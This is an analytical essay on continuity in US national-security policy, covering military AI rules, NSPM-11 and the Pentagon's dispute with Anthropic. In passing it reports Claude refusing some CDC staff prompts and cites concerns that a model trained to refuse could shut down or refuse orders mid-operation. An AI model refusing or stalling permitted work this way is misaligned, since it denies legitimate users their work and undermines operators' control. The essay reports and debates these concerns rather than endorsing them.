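Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but must still undergo testing and follow the rule on human judgment. They are semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, supervised weapons that defend drones, and weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target objects such as incoming missiles, not people. The Navy has used one such defensive weapon, the Phalanx gun, since 1980.

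The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but lawyers must still review every weapon.

Outsiders can't tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
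| Main standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Same |
| Defensive weapons that skip the review | Those protecting crewed bases, vehicles and ships | Also those protecting drones |
| Armed drone that loses its radio link | If semi-autonomous, must not choose new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| AI | No specific rules | Ethical principles and extra testing |
| Advice for reviewers | No standing group | A working group of officials from across the department |

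Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", and a comparison with the earlier version mostly supports this. Dropping the rule on radio links loosened the policy less than it appears to, because a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon and so would normally need the senior review anyway. The new exemption for weapons that defend drones benefits the armed forces more clearly. Seven months after the revision, the Pentagon announced Replicator, its plan to field thousands of drones.

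Trump's first administration kept the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons that it inherited from Obama, making only an administrative amendment in May 2017. It added a limit of its own in February 2020, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for military AI. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for AI, the department must take steps to minimize unintended bias, staff must be able to trace how a system works, testing must show that the system is reliable for defined uses, and someone must be able to shut it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Biden's Pentagon reaffirmed the principles in 2021 and included them in its 2023 update of the directive. The principles were easy for both parties to keep because none of them forbids a particular use of AI.

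### NSM-25 and its list of banned uses

Biden's NSM-25 pushed agencies to use more AI, as Trump's policies have done. Its companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), restricted some uses and banned others. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the framework extended beyond weapons to software that analyzes intelligence or helps choose targets.

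The banned uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

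A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt if they took precautions. It included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and labeling someone a suspected terrorist. An agency had to assess the risks and benefits, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep a human overseeing important decisions. It also had to list its high-impact uses every year. The agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these precautions but not the outright bans.

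### What NSPM-11 dropped, kept and replaced

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which takes in the framework. The table compares the main provisions.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking people for exercising their rights | Banned by name | No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" | General duty |
| Free speech | No unlawful suppression | No censorship or "ideological bias" | Kept, reworded |
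| AI in nuclear decisions | Humans must stay involved | No provision | Dropped |
| AI estimates of civilian casualties | Only with testing and trained oversight | No provision | Dropped |
| Inferring religion or politics from biometrics alone | Banned | No provision | Dropped |
| High-impact uses | Listed, with set precautions | Officials to write a new policy within 90 days | Left to later rules |
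| Testing | Required for high-impact uses | Required for AI across the agencies, with methods due within 120 days | Kept in general terms |
| Responsibility | Agency heads and chief AI officers | Commanders and agency heads | Kept |

NSPM-11 also has clauses on AI suppliers, which came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and the company Anthropic.

The White House text uses the phrase "human oversight" once, in a passage accusing competitors of neglecting it. The text requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is weaker than requiring human judgment over the use of force, because the corrective action can come after the system has fired.

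EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. Where the old bans repeated existing law, their repeal removed less protection than the table suggests. The government may not unlawfully suppress speech, whether or not a memorandum forbids it. The repeal matters more for uses that are otherwise legal, such as relying on a poorly tested program to count the civilians near a target.

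Some of the lost precautions could return. NSPM-11 directs officials to align the new policy on AI use with the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, which the Trump administration issued in April 2025, have their own category of high-impact uses and require testing, impact assessments and human oversight. How much of this applies to the military depends on the policy's text and on the classified annex that NSPM-11 also ordered.

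### The new directive

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a new Directive 3000.09 consistent with the memorandum's policy of faster adoption, and required him to review it every year after that. No new version was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a version that it has not released. A 2023 law requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress may know more than the public does.

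Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the update would loosen the rules. It could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still loosen them elsewhere, for example by exempting more weapons from the senior review.

### Congress tries to write the limits into law

Before 2026, Congress mostly required the Pentagon to report on its own rules. The defense act for 2025 ordered yearly reports on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons. It also declared a policy that AI should not compromise human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The act for 2026 required the Pentagon to tell the defense committees when it waived Directive 3000.09, why, and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in that act, many of them meant to speed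 up adoption.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its version of the next defense bill, which it finished on June 10, 2026. Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons had drafted most of the AI language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

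According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or shut them down. The weapons would have to record which targets they selected and why, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The bill would write the directive's review process into law. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, which may help explain why Republicans accepted it.

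NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what human judgment in an attack would look like. Even a vague phrase would be harder to remove once written into law, and the rules on supervision and record-keeping are precise enough for compliance to be checked. Some senators wanted stricter limits. A bill from Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would have barred AI from helping to target nuclear weapons as well as from launching them, but the committee left that out.

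The table of contents of the House Armed Services Committee's draft lists a program for reporting AI incidents, a section on updating policy for autonomous systems, and a framework for deploying AI models quickly.

Negotiators then wrote a compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. Its titles on procurement and research list no section on human judgment, nuclear launch or the tracking of protected groups. The Senate's limits could still be in a later title, since the House committee had put its own AI provisions in the one on cyberspace. If negotiators dropped the limits, senators can try again next year, when Democrats, who sponsored most of the 2026 bills on military AI, will control both chambers.

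### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for the first, which passed by 152 votes to 4, and the second, which passed by 166 to 3. Under Trump, it voted against the third, which passed by 164 to 6. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against that resolution.

The resolutions differed, so the change may not be a plain reversal. The first asked the secretary-general for a report, the second set up informal talks, and the third, in 2025, urged governments to finish drafting elements of an international agreement. Biden's officials had opposed a binding treaty and promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, so a Democratic administration might have hesitated over the third resolution too. It probably would not have joined Russia in voting no, since Biden's administration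 had supported the first two and abstaining was an option.

### Speed against testing

The administration argues that slow rules lead to deaths and could lose wars. NSPM-11 attributes delays in AI to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents, and presents AI as a way to strike more precisely and harm fewer civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months.

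The best support for this view comes from Ukraine, where drone makers keep changing their software to beat enemy jamming. Under Directive 3000.09, a substantial change in enemy countermeasures can trigger a new senior review. The approval process requires three officials and was designed for missiles that take years to build, so it is poorly suited to that pace. But the first approval can be broad enough to cover later updates, and the review can be waived in an emergency.

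Critics fear that haste will shorten testing. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of an update that compressed testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). His questions covered friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He also asked whether enemies might deliberately cause an accident to turn a host country against American bases. About a week later he had received no answer.

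The worry about friendly fire has a precedent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The crews could have intervened, so having a human present was not enough to prevent the shootdowns.

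The office that checks whether weapons work in combat conditions is shrinking. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as expected against an enemy who adapts.

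No published case shows that the review delayed a useful weapon or caught a dangerous one, and the Pentagon's secrecy makes both claims hard to test. Replicator fell short while the directive was in force, but production and training were the likelier obstacles. The strike on the school in Minab in February 2026 came before NSPM-11, when NSM-25 and its framework still applied, so it can't show that repealing those rules caused harm. It also gives some reason to doubt that the rules would prevent such a strike, since the reported cause was outdated data.

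Horowitz, who served under Biden, is less worried than Gallego about a new directive. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. But he wants Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. Reliability alone would not protect foreign civilians, since a weapon can work as designed and still kill people it should have spared.

### Scoring the case

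The scores here cover only limits, since the record of the programs has already supplied the marks for agency preference and power.

| Handover | Limits | Log of later changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Obama to Trump | Kept | 2020: ethical principles |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | Kept | 2023: directive revised. 2024: NSM-25 and its framework |
| 2025, Biden to Trump | Changed in detail | June 2026: NSPM-11 replaces NSM-25 and orders a new directive |

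The 2025 mark reflects a small tightening, the December 2025 law on reporting waivers. The directive and NSM-25 were both still in force on January 20, 2026. Like the firings at the surveillance oversight board, the cuts to the testing office weakened enforcement without changing a rule, so they don't affect the mark. The UN vote doesn't affect it either, because the resolutions are not binding.

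The one-year window misses the main event, NSPM-11, which came four and a half months after the window closed. With an 18-month window, the bans in Biden's framework would count as reversed, and the mark for the directive would depend on a text that is not public.

A forecast of "no change" would have been good for Directive 3000.09 at all three handovers but poor for NSM-25, which lasted 19 months. The Pentagon wrote the directive for itself, and it does not ban any weapon. The White House issued NSM-25 less than three months before Biden left office, and its framework listed things that agencies could not do. That difference may explain why the directive lasted longer. Timing may also explain it, because military AI was a small enough issue in 2017 that Trump had little reason to change the rules, and by 2026 the armed forces were using it in a war.

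## Limits set by AI companies and the Pentagon's response

The government set limits for itself in Directive 3000.09 and NSM-25. AI companies have also restricted what the government may do with their products. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions.

### How a supplier can limit the government

A company has four ways to restrict a government customer:

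- Contract terms. Both sides sign an agreement that rules out certain uses. If the customer breaks it, the company can sue or leave, but it first has to find out.
- A usage policy. The company lists forbidden uses, and customers accept the list when they buy. It can write a looser list for some customers.
- Technical safeguards. The company trains the model to refuse some requests or adds software that blocks them. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.
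- Refusal to sell. This needs no monitoring, but a competitor can take the contract.

Apple could resist the FBI because it had built phones that it couldn't open itself. A company that relies on a contract or usage policy lacks that protection once the government has the software.

### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to quit Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, and about a dozen resigned. In June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract. A week later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, pledged that Google would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. He said the company would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

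The Pentagon lost a supplier but kept the program. Other companies took over the work, above all Palantir.

Google dropped the pledge on February 4, 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. The industry had started to move before Trump returned, even though the timing of Google's decision suggests a gesture to him. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, under Biden. In July 2025 Google won one of the Pentagon's four AI contracts.

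### Anthropic's two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the Anthropic dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

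Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The government's version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring software can't block anything. The company also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or shut off a model after delivery.

Trump's Pentagon at first accepted these terms. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of the four contracts.

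The conflict began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial AI models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since together they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

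Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The bombing of Iran, in which US forces reportedly used Claude, began the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

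### Each side's case

Hegseth argued that the president and the voters should decide how the military fights, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wrote in a four-page memo that AI models are easy to manipulate and that a hostile supplier could disable one or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Michael also objected to terms that bound the Pentagon more tightly than the law does. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban.

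Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that a mistake could be fatal. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI allows surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For instance, agencies can already buy commercial records about Americans without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of them into detailed profiles. Anthropic also said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

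Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed most about uses that the law does not forbid. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would have let it put Claude in weapons that Anthropic considered the model unfit to run, because no US law bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 permits them after testing and senior review. Hegseth's side also has a fair point that if every supplier added its own conditions, commanders would have to follow many sets of private rules written by people voters cannot remove.

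That point justifies buying from another company much more than it justifies forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic at all. The government soon retreated from that order. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that Justice Department lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

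### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the other AI model makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI maintained that it had kept similar red lines by other means. Its contract allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but barred using them to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models on cloud servers, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

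In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater". The weapons clause is indeed weaker than Anthropic's ban, because Pentagon policy does not require a human to approve each attack. A weapon that passed the senior review could probably satisfy the clause and still choose its own targets. But OpenAI may have the stronger technical protection, because a company that runs its own servers can block a request, whereas Anthropic could only rely on the Pentagon to keep its word.

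### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote the first, now known as Section 3252, in 2010 to keep an "adversary" from sabotaging military systems through their suppliers. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

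| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the designation | April 8: judges refuse to pause it |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Latest known position | Designation not in force | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

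In March Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), but her order left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, and refused Anthropic's request to pause the designation (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies could keep buying from the company.

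The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, according to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had also changed its explanation. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Once it was clear that the company had no such access, government lawyers argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining justification was distrust of the company.

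The Pentagon's conduct also undercut its claim of danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

After the August ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because Lin's decision did not cover the designation under the 2018 act.

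The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation a month later. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in an operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

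Katsas's concern applies better to a model trained to refuse orders than to a contract clause, which can't switch anything off. A model built by a company with strong views about weapons might well refuse an order at a bad moment. The Pentagon can't inspect the model's training directly, but it can test each version before use, as it already does.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.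 Those three cases are a poor guide to the odds without a count of the similar requests the court denied, and it denies the great majority.

### NSPM-11's clauses on suppliers

While the cases were in court, Trump made parts of the Pentagon's position general policy. His June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires that no company be able, without the government's approval, to disable or alter an AI system that national security agencies use. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy.

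The first clause addresses a real risk, since no army wants a weapon that its manufacturer can turn off. Anthropic would give up little under it, because the company already lacked that ability. A supplier that runs its models on its own servers, with its own safety software, would give up more. OpenAI, for example, might need approval each time it tightened a filter.

The second clause could reach further, because a policy of fast adoption is broad enough that officials could treat a company's refusal to allow some lawful use as a violation. Companies would then have reason not to ask for limits. A later president could withdraw both clauses with a signature, but contracts signed in the meantime would probably keep the looser terms until they expired or the parties renegotiated them.

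### Would a Democratic administration have done the same?

Biden's agencies bought Claude with both of Anthropic's bans in place, and there is no public sign that they objected. Biden's framework for national security AI banned tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. This overlaps with Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, so a Democratic Pentagon would have had less to gain from removing it.

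The court filings also suggest a partial divide between the political parties. According to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and then the Pentagon under Obama, filed a brief for Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries. At the main stage of the case, about fifteen outside briefs backed the company, and a fellow at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute filed the only one backing the government. But a group that included Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, also filed a brief for Anthropic. The judges did not split strictly by party either. Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed the two judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, but Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

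Other evidence points toward a clash under any president. Trump's Pentagon had accepted the same bans for most of 2025, so the election alone can't explain the demand. The change that fall was a plan to offer Claude across the department, which would extend restrictions from a few specialist users to everybody. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was also stricter than Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had kept under both parties. Biden's officials revised that directive without banning any weapon, and they might eventually have wanted Claude for a use that the directive allowed but Anthropic banned.

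Democrats have also tried to force a technology company to cooperate, as when Obama's Justice Department took Apple to court over the San Bernardino iPhone. But the department asked a judge for an order first, and it did not tell other companies to stop doing business with Apple.

A Democratic administration would probably have asked for broader terms as its use of AI grew, and might have dropped Anthropic if the talks failed. It seems much less likely that it would have declared an American company a security risk for refusing. The government would ordinarily end such a relationship through procurement channels, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, but the Pentagon chose a rarely used law instead. This forecast rests on the fact that no earlier administration had done this to an American company in a contract dispute, though those administrations had never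 faced a refusal from an AI supplier.

### Scoring the case

| Company limit and handover | Mark | Log of later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge, 2021 | Kept | – |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Reversed | – |
| Anthropic's two bans, 2025 | Kept | February–March 2026: Pentagon demands their removal by a deadline, then blacklists the company |

Google reversed its own pledge, so the 2025 mark does not reflect a government decision. Anthropic's mark is "kept" only because the one-year window closed 38 days before Trump's order. Agency preference changed in its details within the window, since the Pentagon still wanted Claude but no longer accepted the conditions. The evidence for that change comes from Hegseth and Michael, both political appointees. According to Anthropic, its government customers had only praised Claude, so the Pentagon's career staff may have preferred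 to keep the old contract.

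## What persisted across the cases, and why

This table combines the marks from the eight policies for the four most recent handovers. Each cell has three letters, for agency preference, power and limits in that order. K means kept, C means changed in detail and R means reversed. A question mark means thin evidence or a close call. The table excludes AI companies' own restrictions because the government did not set them.

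| Case | 2009, Bush to Obama | 2017, Obama to Trump | 2021, Trump to Biden | 2025, Biden to Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | K K K | K C C? | K K C | K K K? |
| Drone strikes | K K K | K K C? | K? K C | K? C C? |
| Chip export controls | – | K K K | K K K | K? C? C? |
| Encryption | K K K | K K K | K K K | K? K K |
| Coercive interrogation | R? R? R | K K K | K K K | K K K |
| Bulk phone records | K K K | K K K | K? K K | K? K K |
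| Landmines | K K K | K K K | K K K | K K R |
| Military AI | – | K C K | K K K | K? C C |

In 29 of the 30 scored cells, the agencies still wanted the same thing a year after the handover. The government's powers stayed the same in 24 cells, and the limits on those powers stayed the same in 21. The limits changed in four of the eight cells for 2025, but in only five of the 22 earlier cells.

In nine of the 24 cells where power did not change, the government lacked the power throughout, as with access to encrypted messages. Any explanation of continuity therefore has to cover why agencies repeatedly fail to gain some powers as well as why they retain others.

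Eight of the 15 question marks are on agency preference. Five of those are in 2025, when the public evidence was largely what Trump's appointees said or the fact that agencies said nothing. The 2025 marks for drones, chips and Section 702 may understate the change, and the 2009 marks for interrogation may overstate it.

The one-year window also misses the end of bulk phone records collection, most of the landmine reversals, NSPM-11, and the lapse of Section 702. A good explanation has to account for those too.

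### The rival explanations

Glennon took the phrase "double government" from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist who argued that Britain's monarchy and House of Lords played a ceremonial role while the cabinet and the House of Commons governed. In Glennon's American version, the president, Congress and the courts lend legitimacy to decisions that several hundred senior officials in the security agencies have already mostly made. He calls these officials "Trumanites" because President Truman signed the 1947 law that created the CIA and the National Security Council.

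Glennon attributes the officials' behavior to incentives, not conspiracy. A growing program brings them money, staff and new missions, and a shrinking one takes these away. Officials also vastly outnumber the people a president brings in. In 2004, 247 of the 668,000 civilian employees of the Defense Department and related agencies were political appointees. Glennon thinks officials would generally obey a president who ordered a complete change of course. He expects presidents almost never to give that order, because officials write most of the orders that presidents sign, and overriding them would do a president too much harm. If he is right, agencies should get most of what they want whoever wins the election, and Congress and the courts should rarely stop them.

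Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, gives Congress and the courts the leading part. Goldsmith (2012), in *Power and Constraint*, a lecture delivered two months before that year's election, gave five reasons why Obama had kept so many of Bush's policies:

- Presidents know that the public will hold them responsible for a catastrophe, so they avoid risks.
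- Secret intelligence makes threats look much worse from inside the White House than from outside.
- Each president inherits legal claims that earlier presidents made, and seldom gives one up.
- Below the top jobs, the same people go on working on the same problems.
- Courts and Congress had already cut Bush's policies back before Obama inherited them.

Goldsmith considered the last reason the most important. Between 2004 and 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees had due-process rights and could challenge their detention in American courts. Congress restricted interrogation in 2005 and put new checks on surveillance in 2008. These rulings and laws pushed Bush toward a middle ground, and Congress later pushed Obama toward it from the other direction by blocking the closure of Guantánamo. On this account, a policy lasts once courts and Congress have reviewed and revised it, and until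 then it can change with each election.

In spring 2008, Goldsmith also correctly predicted that the next president, even if it were Obama, would not undo Bush's counterterrorism policies, according to Harvard Law School's *A harmonious system of mutual frustration*. A correct forecast counts for more than an explanation fitted afterward. But the continuity he describes begins in Bush's last years. In *Last Word (from Me) on Bush-Obama Continuity*, Goldsmith (2012) agreed that the early Bush administration's approach to presidential power was unprecedented in wartime.

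Patrick Porter (2018) argues in *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed* that the strategy persists out of habit. American foreign policy experts, whom Obama adviser Ben Rhodes called "the Blob", treat military dominance as the natural choice, so they debate how to pursue it and hardly ever whether to. Porter's two test cases are Bill Clinton and Donald Trump in his first year, who both promised change but kept the basic strategy. The Belfer Center's *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy*, a short version of the argument, adds that presidents who want change struggle to find suitable staff, because experienced appointees defend the status quo and outsiders may be inept. Porter expects a real change of strategy only after a severe shock, and only under a president willing to accept the political damage.

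Porter wrote about the overall direction of foreign policy, which is much broader than any of the eight cases here. His theory is better at explaining why some policies are never proposed than which chips Nvidia may sell. Clinton and Trump may also have kept the strategy because they thought the alternatives were worse, and it is hard to distinguish that judgment from habit with only two cases.

Three more explanations give officials and experts a smaller role. One is fear of blame, which Goldsmith lists first. James Jones, Obama's first national security adviser, asked who would want to give up a power three weeks before something happened. Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, in Reason's *National Security State*, finds fear of blame at least as convincing as Glennon's theory. He points to the failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, which helped bring about body scanners at airports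 and more drone strikes.

Rivalry with China is another possible explanation, since it gives both parties the same reason to restrict chips and buy military AI. The last is industry, whose interests change little between administrations. Christopher Layne, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, links the two, arguing that the foreign policy establishment has close ties to the corporate and financial elite, and that its worldview makes the United States unlikely to accommodate China's rise peacefully. On chips, however, the two pressures conflict, because Nvidia wants to sell to China.

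### Four cases that separate them

All six explanations predict that drone strikes would continue from Bush to Obama, so that case doesn't help us choose between them. Four other cases do, and the table gives the verdict for each, with the main reason.

| Explanation | Chip reversals, 2025 | Encryption since 1993 | Landmine swings since 2014 | Section 702 lapse, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide (Glennon) | Poor fit: Trump decided | Poor fit: the FBI kept losing | Poor fit: the Pentagon wanted mines throughout | Partial fit: Congress refused, but collection continued |
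| Courts and Congress settle policy (Goldsmith) | Good fit: neither had settled which chips China could buy | Good fit: the 1994 exemption held | Good fit: Congress never wrote the rules into law | Poor fit: Congress had settled the program |
| Establishment habit (Porter) | Partial fit: both sides wanted to stay ahead of China | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Partial fit: the choice of an outsider set it off |
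| Fear of blame | Good fit: voters would not trace an attack to a chip sale | Poor fit: attacks brought no law | Good fit: US forces barely use mines | Good fit: collection would not stop at once |
| Rivalry with China | Poor fit: controls loosened twice | Partial fit: Chinese hacking strengthened the case for encryption | Poor fit: rules swung while the rivalry grew | No clear prediction |
| Industry interests | Partial fit: Nvidia won in July and December but lost in April | Good fit: companies resisted the FBI | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

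Glennon's theory does worst here, partly because the four cases are unfavorable to it. In each, somebody overruled an agency or at least ignored its advice. The theory does much better on the bulk phone records program before the Snowden leak and on the steady growth of military AI.

The outcome on encryption can't by itself test Glennon's theory that security officials run policy. He predicts that policy will change little from one president to the next, and encryption policy has changed little at every handover since 2001. But it was kept from changing by the FBI's opponents, including companies, members of Congress, Obama's White House and other security agencies. The theory also has to explain what happens when officials disagree.

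They also disagreed over chips. Some of them reportedly limited how far Trump loosened the controls, but he made both decisions to loosen them himself.

Landmines are the clearest evidence of presidential control, because the rules changed from president to president while the Pentagon's view hardly changed. Goldsmith's theory readily explains this, since neither Congress nor the courts had settled the question. However, a lasting law may be a result of agreement more than a cause of it.

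The lapse of Section 702 is a problem for Goldsmith's argument. Congress had created the program, and courts had reviewed it every year. In 2012, Goldsmith cited the 2008 law behind it as an example of checks that made surveillance more legitimate. Congress later let Section 702 expire against the wishes of both the agencies and the president.

In the same lecture, Goldsmith argued that Congress gives a president more room when it trusts that president on the issue at hand. Few people complained when Bush released hundreds of detainees from Guantánamo, and Obama met little resistance over drones because Republicans liked the policy and Democrats liked the president. The lapse of Section 702 fits this argument well. Most House Democrats voted to renew it under Biden in 2024 but rejected even a short extension under Trump in June 2026, while Republican opposition shrank.

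Porter's staffing problem appeared in the same episode, when the program lost its Democratic votes because Trump chose an outsider, Bill Pulte. Newsday (2026) reported on the eve of the lapse that Trump was nominating a permanent director more acceptable to both parties, but lawmakers were about to leave for a recess. A theory about lasting interests can't be expected to predict such timing.

### Glennon's critics and his replies

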